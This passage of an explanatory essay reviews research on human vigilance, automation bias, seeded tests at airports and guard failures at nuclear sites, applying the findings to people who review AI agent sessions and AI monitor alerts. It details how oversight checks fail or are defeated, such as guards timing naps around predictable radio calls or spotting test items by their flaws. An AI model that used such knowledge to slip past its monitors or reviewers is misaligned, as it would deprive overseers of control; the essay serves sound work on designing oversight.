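Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra items singly through the task and found this worked as well as presenting them in a burst. Both methods raised hits, while false alarms stayed below about 2%. In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared among the extra items. Practice on one kind of problem may therefore do little to improve detection of another.

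Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have been less successful. Researchers have used eye trackers to show searchers in real time which parts of a display they had not looked at, much as in the proposal Bainbridge mentioned. Becker and colleagues report that this neither made the searches more thorough nor reduced the prevalence effect. Video recording improved detection overall, but people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

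Changing the question had a larger effect. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments in which people picked out the object most like the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. This sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect. But people using this strategy also pick an object when there is no target, so somebody still has to decide whether the object is a target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added that second decision, the effect returned, which suggests that people can locate a rare target and still be reluctant to call it one.

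### Checking a machine that is usually right

A person who checks a reliable machine's decisions is also looking for something rare, so the formula applies here too. If the machine makes a mistake on one item in 50, a checker with d' = 2 who minimises total errors catches 17% of the mistakes. If the machine improves to one mistake in 200, the same checker catches only 5%, although fewer mistakes get through in total.

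Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. Some reduction is reasonable, since a pocket calculator's answers don't need rechecking. Most definitions therefore also require that the person checks less often than some proper standard and that performance suffers, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. An employer who has never said how often to check an automated monitor will find it hard to show that the person overseeing it was complacent.

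Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known test, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. People used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while a program monitored the system for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The program's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught 82% of the program's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant.

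In a second experiment, people with no other tasks caught the automation's failures efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Competing work was therefore an important part of the problem. This is a concern for guards in alarm stations, who often have other duties. The result is less reassuring than it may seem for a reviewer with a single task, because even the more reliable program missed about one malfunction in eight, which is often enough to give a person good reason to keep checking.

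*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

One possible explanation is that reliable machines let people's minds wander, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* proposes that complacency links reliability to mind wandering. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 people supervising automation of varying reliability, and their mind wandering did not depend on its reliability. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, but people may check a reliable machine less while still thinking about their work.

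Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act when it gives no alert, despite contrary evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with accurate gauges. Some also had a computer that pointed out events they needed to respond to. When the computer missed an event, students with the computer responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

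Trusting the machine when it raises no alarm may be the more serious error in monitoring, because nothing prompts the watcher to look again. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that in medicine the bias toward trusting the machine is strongest when it advises that a case is normal.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought the two lines of research together, arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both come largely from where people direct their attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and practice does not eliminate complacency. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which seems slightly too strong. In another flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow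 wrong instructions from the computer, though no better at noticing events it had missed.

### Alarms that are usually false

A monitor can be accurate overall and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI monitor reads 100,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are bad. It flags 95% of the bad sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives 95 true alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alerts are real problems. A reviewer with d' = 2 who minimises total errors would act on only about 16% of the true alerts, stopping 15 or 16 of the 95 bad sessions the monitor flagged.

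People respond less to alarms that are often false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten people roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none. If watchers in a real alarm station matched their response rate in this way to alarms that were true 2% of the time, they would ignore nearly all of them.

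People who monitor real systems usually have evidence besides the alarm. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. About 45% of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of them, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often acted before the warning came, because they could already see the aircraft converging. A guard with a clear recording of the fence may also be able to tell which warnings to ignore, but a reviewer who has only two minutes for a long agent record may not.

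*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that people may perform worse with a machine that is less than about 70–75% reliable than with no machine. This figure is a poor guide to monitors for rare problems. For example, the AI monitor described above classifies 95% of sessions correctly, but almost all its alerts are false.

### Advice from AI systems

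Recent experiments have found similar errors when the advice comes from modern AI. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors could consult a language model's recommendations on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those given error-free recommendations. All 44 had been trained to use AI, so their training did not remove the bias.

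Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Here again, the incentives discouraged detection, because finding a problem meant more work. A human reviewer who has to write a report for every alert they pass on, but can dismiss an alert with one click, has the same incentive.

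People who were sceptical of AI found more errors in this experiment, and attitude predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so the finding doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would help.

Neither experiment tested what happens after a long run of correct advice, when errors have become very rare. Researchers proposed such a test in May 2026. In a simulated phishing task, 200 people would check an AI's verdicts after streaks of accurate ones. The researchers expect the streaks to make people worse at catching the AI's eventual mistakes, but the proposal has no results yet.

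### Adding a second checker

Employers often respond to missed problems by adding a second person. If two checkers catch problems independently, with hit rates h₁ and h₂, the chance that at least one of them catches a given problem is:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)

In the earlier example, two watchers who each caught 84% together caught 97% because a report from either was enough. If both have to agree before anyone acts, they catch only 71%, although false alarms fall from 16% to about 2.5%. Requiring two people to approve stopping an agent therefore reduces both detections and false alarms, while requiring two people to approve dismissing an alert increases both.

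Adding a second checker also compensates only weakly for a strict criterion. Two independent checkers who each catch 17% of problems catch 31% together, while a single checker with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion catches 84%.

In practice, checkers are rarely independent. If they see the same display, both may miss the same well-hidden problem. Two checkers who each catch 84% of problems would together catch 97% if their misses were independent, but only 91% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Each may also try less hard because they know the other is checking. If both hit rates fall from 84% to 60%, the pair catches no more than one attentive person would alone.

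The evidence on pairs is mixed. In the watch experiments by Wiener and by Garcia and colleagues, two people detected more than one person did. But when Wolfe's group had two people search the same images for rare targets, the pair missed as many targets as its better member did alone, according to Chen and Howe. Becker and colleagues cite a later experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which double reading did reduce the prevalence effect.

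Chen and Howe compared double reading with an alternative that used the same amount of labour. In double reading, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, as in breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria. In the alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The extra images made people more willing to report a target, but neither of two experiments gave convincing evidence of better sensitivity. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

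Two people working together can also place the same trust in a machine. In a flight experiment that Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the computer had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions.

People may relax when they share a task with a machine, as they may with a human colleague. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people inspect circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had checked the boards and marked defects. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined almost the whole surface of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The people working with the robot seem to have looked in the right places but with less attention,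 so a record of where they looked would not have revealed the problem.

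## Measurements of watchers at work

Cymek and colleagues could tell that people working after the robot were less attentive only because they knew which five defects it had missed. Employers rarely know what there was to find. When a bag goes through an airport checkpoint unopened, nobody learns whether it held a weapon. Airports therefore plant weapons to test screeners, either as images on the X-ray screen or as objects carried by testers posing as passengers.

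### Threat image projection

In threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales point out that in 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport that used two libraries of about 1,000 images each. More than half of the images showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each item was shown from four angles. The threat image projection software placed a random image at a random position in about 2.9% of bags. Other airports use rates between 1% and 4%.

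A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. At the airport studied in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), screeners also find out when they have missed a projection. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports add rewards or penalties.

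The software logs each projection as a hit or a miss, but most systems give no usable false alarm rate. A screener may send a real bag for a hand search because of a water bottle, and the log doesn't distinguish such cases from mistaken reports of weapons, so researchers can't calculate sensitivity or the criterion from it. Some systems show a complete pre-recorded bag instead, so the airport can also insert harmless bags and count false alarms.

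### Detection over a session

European rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a 10-minute break or moves to another task. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than from studies of baggage screening.

Latscha and colleagues analysed 642,035 projections seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. The screeners missed about 13% of projections at the checkpoint. Their hit rate fell slightly as a session went on. If the projections were spread evenly over 20 minutes, the reported effect is a drop of about one percentage point from start to finish. The drop was steeper when screeners had more bags per minute.

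The same screeners also worked in a quiet room away from the passengers, where their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher. But the rate fell just as quickly there, so noise and queues of impatient passengers probably don't explain the decline.

A smaller study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), tested longer sessions. Over four months, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups had almost identical hit rates, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the long sessions, the hit rate fell significantly only when screeners handled many images per minute.

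This is limited evidence about hour-long sessions, because the screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. The analysis also included only about 6,300 projections. At an average workload, the best estimate was a drop of about 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of time on task, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of nearly two points to a very slight rise.

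A heavy workload can produce a larger decline. Buser and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, who found that when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share of projections they missed more than doubled. Screeners with fewer images showed no such decline.

Screeners seem to change how they search rather than lose the ability to recognise weapons. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified screeners inspected images for four hours. Their hits and false alarms both fell, while their sensitivity stayed the same. In the study by Latscha and colleagues, as the session went on, screeners spent less time on the projections they missed, but the time they took to find the others barely changed. This fits Rubinstein's 2020 proposal that people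 save effort by giving up searches sooner.

Buser also describes an hour-long laboratory test of 71 professional screeners, in which sensitivity did not fall. After the first 20 minutes, false alarms dropped when one image in eight contained a weapon and rose when half did. This fits Craig's explanation. Ten-minute breaks did not affect detection, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

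### Why the decline is smaller than in the laboratory

Short sessions cannot fully explain the small decline at airports. By Teichner's timing, a 20-minute session should reveal much of the laboratory decline.

A more likely reason is that screeners have time to look again. In the four-month study, they had up to 20 seconds for each image, so someone whose attention lapsed for a moment could still check it, while Mackworth's watchers had only a moment to notice each double jump. Screeners also have more to do than Mackworth's watchers had, because they must make a decision about every bag and often find ordinary prohibited items such as liquids.

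The measurements may also understate the decline. If many projected weapons are easy to see, a tired screener will still find them, and the hit rate will barely fall even if the screener has become worse at finding well-hidden ones.

Studies of other inspection jobs have had mixed results. In 1989, Hartley and colleagues found that people searching for weeds from aircraft got worse over several hours. In 1995, Spencer and Schurman found no decline among inspectors who spent four hours checking metal for flaws with an electrical probe. The metal inspectors set their own pace, while people in an aircraft have to search the ground before it passes out of view. Alerts wait in a queue for an AI reviewer, as bags do for an airport screener, so airport results are a better guide to the AI reviewer's job than to that of a guard watching live cameras.

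### Covert tests at checkpoints

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. The test can cover hand and body searches as well as X-ray screening. Buser and colleagues compared projection records with almost 1,200 covert tests of X-ray screeners at the same airport. The screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projections. Those who did better on projections also did better in covert tests. The reported relationship implies that if one screener has a 79% chance of passing a covert test, another who is one standard deviation better on projections would have a chance of about 85%.

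American results were far worse. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoint staff failed 67 of 70 tests with mock explosives or banned weapons. It cited officials briefed on a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA. The detection rate was 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 12%.

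That interval covers only chance variation, and the sample may not represent the country. Fishel and colleagues referred to dozens of airports, but The Washington Times (2015) reported that the inspector general's investigators had tested eight. TSA conducts or oversees screening at 450 airports, according to DHS OIG's unclassified summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015).

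The failure rate alone is also weak evidence about attentiveness, because the inspector general blamed technology and TSA's procedures as well as human error. Even an attentive watcher cannot notice a hidden object that the scanner does not register. The European figure of 79% excludes items hidden on the body and comes from tests that the airport ran itself, so it is not directly comparable.

Tests run by the organisation being tested can be too easy. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that an independent contractor's check of one of TSA's covert testing programmes indicated that TSA's data probably overstated how well its staff performed. GAO also found gaps in the projection records, partly because of incompatible software. TSA has since carried out GAO's recommendation that airports submit complete results.

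Later public reports contain few pass rates. The inspector general's office ran another round of tests in 2017, and International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reported that TSA accepted the findings and that the details stayed classified. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reported that Minneapolis–St. Paul airport had failed 95% of tests shortly before the Fourth of July weekend. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests. GAO left TSA's covert-test results out of the public version of an August 2017 report.

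GAO's 2019 review found that TSA's Inspection office chose test scenarios using the agency's risk assessments, while the Security Operations office relied largely on professional judgement. GAO recommended that TSA examine whether tests run by airport officials were covert and consistent, HSToday reported. According to Defense Daily, the Inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 for TSA to fix, but TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process by September 2018.

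### Camera rooms and security operations centres

Evidence about camera operators is weaker because much less of it comes from people at work. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation in which people watched several security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when two appeared and 25% when 25 appeared. The experiment supports the idea that camera watchers miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, but it does not show how often working guards miss intruders. Measuring that would require staged events, like the mock attacks at nuclear sites.

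Analysts in security operations centres review alerts about possible cyberattacks. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of the centres' staff experience burnout. They also report that analysts routinely miss critical signals, but give no detection rate.

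Burnout is a poor measure of how well people detect threats. The professional screeners who worked for an hour without breaks felt more distress but detected weapons just as well. Average response times can also mislead, because they leave out any attack that nobody noticed. A monitoring centre could get better evidence by staging harmless attacks and recording how many its analysts reported and how quickly.

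### How many seeded tests a claim needs

Suppose a watcher has the same chance h of catching each seeded problem, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of passing n tests in a row is hⁿ. To find the lowest hit rate that is still plausible after n straight passes, we can set this chance to 5%:

hⁿ = 0.05, so h = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% lower bound on the hit rate. The table compares a site that runs one test a month with the European airport, where screeners saw an average of 345 projections every six months.

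| Straight passes | 95% lower bound on hit rate | Time at one test a month | Time at the airport's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 10 months | 5 days |
| 29 | 90% | 2 years 5 months | 15 days |
| 59 | 95% | almost 5 years | 1 month |
| 299 | 99% | 25 years | 5 months |

Even a good watcher, with a true hit rate of 95%, has only a 23% chance of passing 29 tests in a row. An employer can allow for one miss, but then needs 46 tests to support a claim that the hit rate is at least 90%. The employer also has to fix the number of tests in advance, because a mediocre watcher who is tested for long enough will eventually pass 29 in a row by luck.

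Pooling tests across guards saves time, but the result then describes the group's average hit rate. If 29 guards each pass one test, that average is likely to be high, but one of the guards could still miss many events.

Comparing watchers with one another raises a different problem. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of projection scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. They found that it followed the Spearman–Brown formula. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability:

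kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the first six months, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended level is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The researchers calculated that reaching 0.9 would take 357 projections per screener, almost four times as many. By the last six months of the four-year study, the number needed had risen to 728, more than any screener saw in that time. Average hit rates had risen to around 90% or more, so the screeners differed less and were harder to rank.

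### What seeded tests can miss

Watchers may spot a test by its flaws rather than by recognising the problem it simulates. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of projected threat images. The screeners saw visual artefacts in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and about a third had at least one of the two. A screener who spots a knife because it seems to float above a suitcase may still be poor at finding real knives.

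Screeners can also come to recognize test images that are repeated. At the average rate, a screener would have seen about 2,800 projections over the four-year study. The two libraries held roughly 500 weapons in total, so each weapon would have appeared about five times, or slightly less often because the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Hit rates rose during the study, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

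Unrepresentative tests are harder to notice because the score can look convincing. In the European covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun. Difficulty mattered even more. In the researchers' model, an average screener at one type of checkpoint would find a gun 82% of the time in the easiest tests and 35% in the hardest. The contrast may be exaggerated, since staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the results. Even so, an airport could raise its pass rate considerably by choosing easier tests. The 29-pass calculation cannot correct for this, because it applies only to problems like the ones in the tests.

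Seeded tests also make problems more common, which changes the behaviour they are meant to measure. Suppose one item in 1,000 is a real problem, and a watcher with d' = 2 sets the criterion to make as few errors as possible. By the formula for the best criterion, the watcher catches fewer than 1% of problems. If seeded tests raise prevalence to 3%, the same watcher catches about 23%. The increase also applies to real problems, provided the watcher can't tell them from tests, but the employer could not expect the same hit rate after stopping the tests.

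Instant feedback can weaken this benefit. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contained no projection. They therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside projections, so that screeners keep expecting some weapons to be real.

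## Two nuclear security failures and their investigations

Airports can count the planted weapons their screeners miss, but guards at nuclear sites almost never face a real intruder. Much of the routine checking only confirms that the guards are awake and at their posts. Investigations at two American sites show how guards can fail despite such checks. At the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania, guards were inattentive on duty for months while their employers' checks found nothing. At the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee, the guards were awake and the alarms went off, but three protesters still reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.

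### A warning at Peach Bottom

In 2007 the security company Wackenhut supplied the guards at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant licensed to Exelon. In late March a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors stationed at the plant. He wrote that guards were exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts, and napped for 10 to 15 minutes or longer in the observation towers and elsewhere. How long they napped depended on how often supervisors called on the radio. Guards woke to answer and went back to sleep, and colleagues sometimes had to wake them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later examined how the agency handled his letter.

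He added that night inspections and staff surveys had failed to catch anyone because guards kept quiet for fear of retaliation. He suggested hidden cameras in the towers and in the ready room, where guards wait to be called out. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

A panel at the NRC's regional office met twice and saw no immediate safety issue, partly because the agency had not substantiated similar allegations in 2005. An engineer who reviewed the history thought the letter contradicted itself, since it said guards had seen colleagues asleep in the towers and also that the sleepers lay out of sight. Both could be true if guards hid only some of the time, but nobody asked the former manager about this. The engineer later said he may have been less sensitive to the concerns because the former manager had raised unsubstantiated ones before.

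On 30 April the regional office referred the matter to Exelon. The office's letter mentioned sleeping in the towers "and other areas", fear of retaliation, and managers who knew but did not act properly. It left out the claim that guards woke one another for radio checks, and the suggestion to watch the staging area.

That same day, four NRC inspectors began a routine scheduled inspection that lasted until 4 May. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) reports that at least two of the four knew about the allegation, but only because one of them had sat on the panel. Nobody changed the inspection to look into it. The inspectors toured three towers and reviewed access control, equipment, training and the land around the plant. They found no inattentive guards, and none of the agency's 11 procedures for scheduled security inspections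 included instructions for detecting them.

Exelon replied on 30 May that it could not substantiate the concerns. Two investigators from its corporate organisation had interviewed nine guards and five Exelon managers and reviewed working hours, disciplinary records and staff complaints. They interviewed nobody from the team that later appeared on video, because that team was off duty at the time. If Exelon had picked nine guards at random from four equal teams, it would have had about an 8% chance of missing that team. The investigators also did not interview any Wackenhut managers or visit the ready room. They told the inspector general that they had concentrated on the towers because the NRC's letter mentioned them.

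An NRC security inspector reviewed the reply the next day. He questioned several of Exelon's checks but judged the reply reasonable. He phoned the plant once, to ask about the radio calls, and the regional office closed the allegation on 22 August.

### The video and the special inspection

A guard at the plant filmed his colleagues on four days, one before the NRC received the letter and three after. According to the NRC inspection team's report, which the agency sent to members of Congress (NRC, 2007), he filmed five colleagues on 12 March, three on 9 June, one on 20 June and three on 10 August. They were ten different people, all from one team. The NRC closed the file 12 days after the last recording.

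On 10 September a reporter from the television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards. This time the agency identified a potentially significant safety issue on the same day. Its inspectors at the plant began extra checks, including at night, and found no inattentive guards. But Exelon had briefed the guards on staying alert that same day, so these checks are weak evidence of how guards behaved on ordinary shifts. NRC staff saw the video on 19 September, and two days later a special team began a reactive inspection, the kind that follows an event or complaint.

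The team found that the ready room was noisy, dimly lit and poorly ventilated. It was also locked, and a file cabinet blocked its only window, so supervisors could not check on the guards unannounced. Guards could stay at one post for a whole 12-hour shift, and some spent much of the shift sitting in this room. In April a plant committee had rejected a $150,000 renovation.

In July, Exelon moved the guards to a larger room with a more moderate temperature. The last recording came three weeks later, and according to the NRC's letter to Exelon, the guard had filmed in both rooms. The move may have helped, but it did not solve the problem.

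Overtime, which the former manager mainly blamed, does not explain the filmed guards' lapses well. None of them had worked more than 12.5 hours on the day of a recording or 57 hours in that week, and the NRC limits were 16 hours in a day and 72 in a week. The lapses happened during both day and night shifts, and at various points in a shift. Exelon had been right that the guards worked within the limits, but it couldn't tell from their hours whether they slept on duty.

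The special team concluded that security at the plant had not significantly degraded. The filmed guards were waiting to respond to a call and had no surveillance duties at the time. Each carried two communication devices, had completed patrols satisfactorily on the days in question, and was not among the first responders in the plant's defence plan. This reasoning works for guards who can be woken by a call when they are needed, but it would not apply to a guard watching a live camera feed.

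Exelon put a supervisor in the ready room around the clock and replaced Wackenhut's guards with its own. In December, the NRC issued Bulletin 2007-01 to ask licensees how they deter inattentiveness.

### What the four checks measured

Exelon's reply in May had cited four measures for keeping guards attentive. The first was radio calls, which checked whether someone at a post could answer. Supervisors called every 15 minutes on night and weekend shifts and every 30 minutes on day shifts. The plant told the NRC that it also made random calls, but the special team found the calls predictable. Exelon began making them in random order on 27 September.

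A 12-minute nap fits between calls that come every 15 minutes. Random timing removes that gap, but it catches a sleeper only if the call goes unanswered. Suppose calls come at random at an average rate of λ per hour, a nap lasts t hours, and the chance that a call during the nap goes unanswered is q. The chance of catching the nap is then:

1 − e^(−λtq)

Supervisors making four radio calls an hour would catch 55% of 12-minute naps if sleeping guards never answered, but only 8% if guards woke, or woke one another, in time to answer nine calls out of ten. The former manager had described this way of defeating the calls. The NRC's reviewers believed that radio calls were the only feasible way for Exelon to catch an inattentive guard, but the regional office never told Exelon how guards reportedly got around the calls.

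Exelon also required guards to stand up and walk around for two or three minutes about every 15 minutes. The rule could help a willing guard stay alert, as brief interruptions did in Jenkins's laboratory watches. But it provided no check on alertness unless somebody saw whether the guard got up, and nobody outside could see into the locked ready room. The plant later described radio commands for seated guards to stand for about two minutes, but a guard could acknowledge such a command without moving. The inspector general criticised the regional office for not asking how Exelon would enforce the rule.

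Supervisors visited each stationary post at least twice per 12-hour shift. These visits showed whether the guard was alert when the supervisor arrived, but the guard had usually had some warning by then. The towers stood more than 40 feet high, and a supervisor had to knock to enter. The former manager had written that guards sat or lay on the hatch door to avoid discovery.

More frequent visits would not have fixed this. Suppose a guard sleeps for a total of one hour in each 12-hour shift. A supervisor who arrives unnoticed at a random time has a one-in-12 chance of finding the guard asleep. With two such visits per shift, the chance of catching the guard at least once is 16% in one shift and 82% over ten. If the guard always has time to wake up before the supervisor arrives, the chance is zero regardless of the number of visits.

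The last measure was "random observations" of guards on post, especially in the towers. Exelon never explained the term. The NRC's reviewers thought it was impossible to observe a guard in a tower without giving warning, so they assumed, without asking, that Exelon meant extra visits at random times. The security inspector told the inspector general that these observations had very little chance of catching anyone, but he still counted them as additional oversight.

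A guard who woke up in time could pass a radio call, a visit or an observation. Combining these checks therefore added little, just as a second human checker adds little when both tend to miss the same problems.

### Why the reports went nowhere

Exelon also searched its complaint and disciplinary records for signs of sleeping guards, but these contain only what people report and what supervisors act on. In April, at a children's baseball game, the guard with the camera showed his recordings to a maintenance technician. The technician told his supervisor, who said the guard should raise it with the security supervisor. In mid-June the guard told a field supervisor, who passed the names of the filmed guards to a lead supervisor. Later that month, supervisors told him to stop bringing video devices into the plant. In September he lost his unescorted access to the site over "trustworthiness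 concerns" and breaches of procedure.

POGO, a watchdog group that had obtained the March letter, wrote to the NRC's chairman that September. It said that guards feared retaliation and had learned to stay silent, and that guards at other plants had also warned the regional office without success. POGO was campaigning for an investigation of that office, so its account is one-sided. But the NRC's special team independently found that two supervisors had done nothing when told about inattentive guards, and that one of them had discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

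Some guards may also have kept quiet because they did not consider what they saw to be inattentiveness. The team interviewed guards who did not regard closing their eyes, or putting their head down on a table for a while, as inattentive. A guard who thought this could honestly tell an interviewer that he had never seen an inattentive colleague.

Wackenhut, Exelon's contractor, also had a specific reason to distrust interviews. In April, the month before Exelon's investigators relied on interviews, Wackenhut had investigated unacceptable behaviour by guards on a different team at the plant. It concluded that several of them had at first lied to investigators and tried to cover up what had happened.

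Even after the video appeared, investigators learned almost nothing about the lapses from interviews. Exelon interviewed nearly every guard, and the NRC's team interviewed seven of the ten in the video. All seven denied being inattentive or seeing anyone else inattentive.

### Would a fuller inquiry have found the problem?

The inspector general found that the regional office had treated two similar allegations very differently within six months, although the second came with the claim that a video existed. NRC guidance told staff not to refer allegations against a licensee's management to that licensee, but two of the three concerns sent to Exelon were about its management. The office's only attempt to verify Exelon's reply was the phone call about the radio checks.

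The inspector general said the office could have contacted the former manager, given Exelon more detail, asked the inspectors at the plant to watch the guards more closely, or added the allegation to the scheduled inspection that began on the day of the referral.

The NRC's review team accepted some of this, agreeing that the office should have looked harder at Exelon's answer about what managers knew. But it held that the office had followed its process on the other two concerns, and that a fuller inquiry might not have changed the result. Guards reportedly knew about the NRC's night inspections. The layout of the towers and the ready room made it hard to surprise anyone, and covert observation could startle armed guards. A regional manager also told the inspector general that guards kept denying everything even after the video came out.

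The two people who did the review had not handled the allegation, but the review was not fully independent because the deputy head of the regional office oversaw it. An NRC adviser who assessed the case separately defended the referral partly by arguing that the concerns involved "an overriding safety issue". This seems to conflict with the panel's view in March that there was no immediate safety issue.

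The defence is persuasive about interviews, because if guards deny what a video shows them doing, interviewing 30 of them instead of nine would probably have produced more denials. It is less persuasive about the other options. The former manager told the inspector general that he could have named guards willing to confirm the sleeping if the NRC had contacted him, and one guard already had recordings. The review team conceded that a call or letter might have led the agency to the ready room.

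An inspector who visited that room would also have found the lock and the blocked window, even if nobody was asleep at the time. These would have shown that supervisors couldn't make surprise checks there, though they wouldn't have proved the allegation. Inspectors can also find inattentive guards during routine tours, as NRC inspectors did at the Indian Point and Beaver Valley plants in 2007.

### The intrusion at Y-12

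Y-12 processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy (DOE), so the NRC does not license it. In 2012 one contractor ran the site and its security equipment while another supplied the guards. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

Three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12 at about 4:20 a.m. on 28 July, according to the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that the protesters cut through three fences and that guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent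 an officer to look.

An officer at a post inside the uranium building, next to where the protesters came in, searched the area with a movable camera. The picture showed the protesters, but the officer did not notice them, even though two had come through the outer fence and were cutting the next one. NNSA allowed guards to use a movable camera for this purpose only if they locked it in position, partly because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing and stay out of its view. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the viewing glass or the gun port.

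When the protesters hammered on the outside of the building, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The officers told investigators that workers often arrived at night without notice. Site officials confirmed that some work took place early in the morning but said the guards' employer was involved in approving it. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

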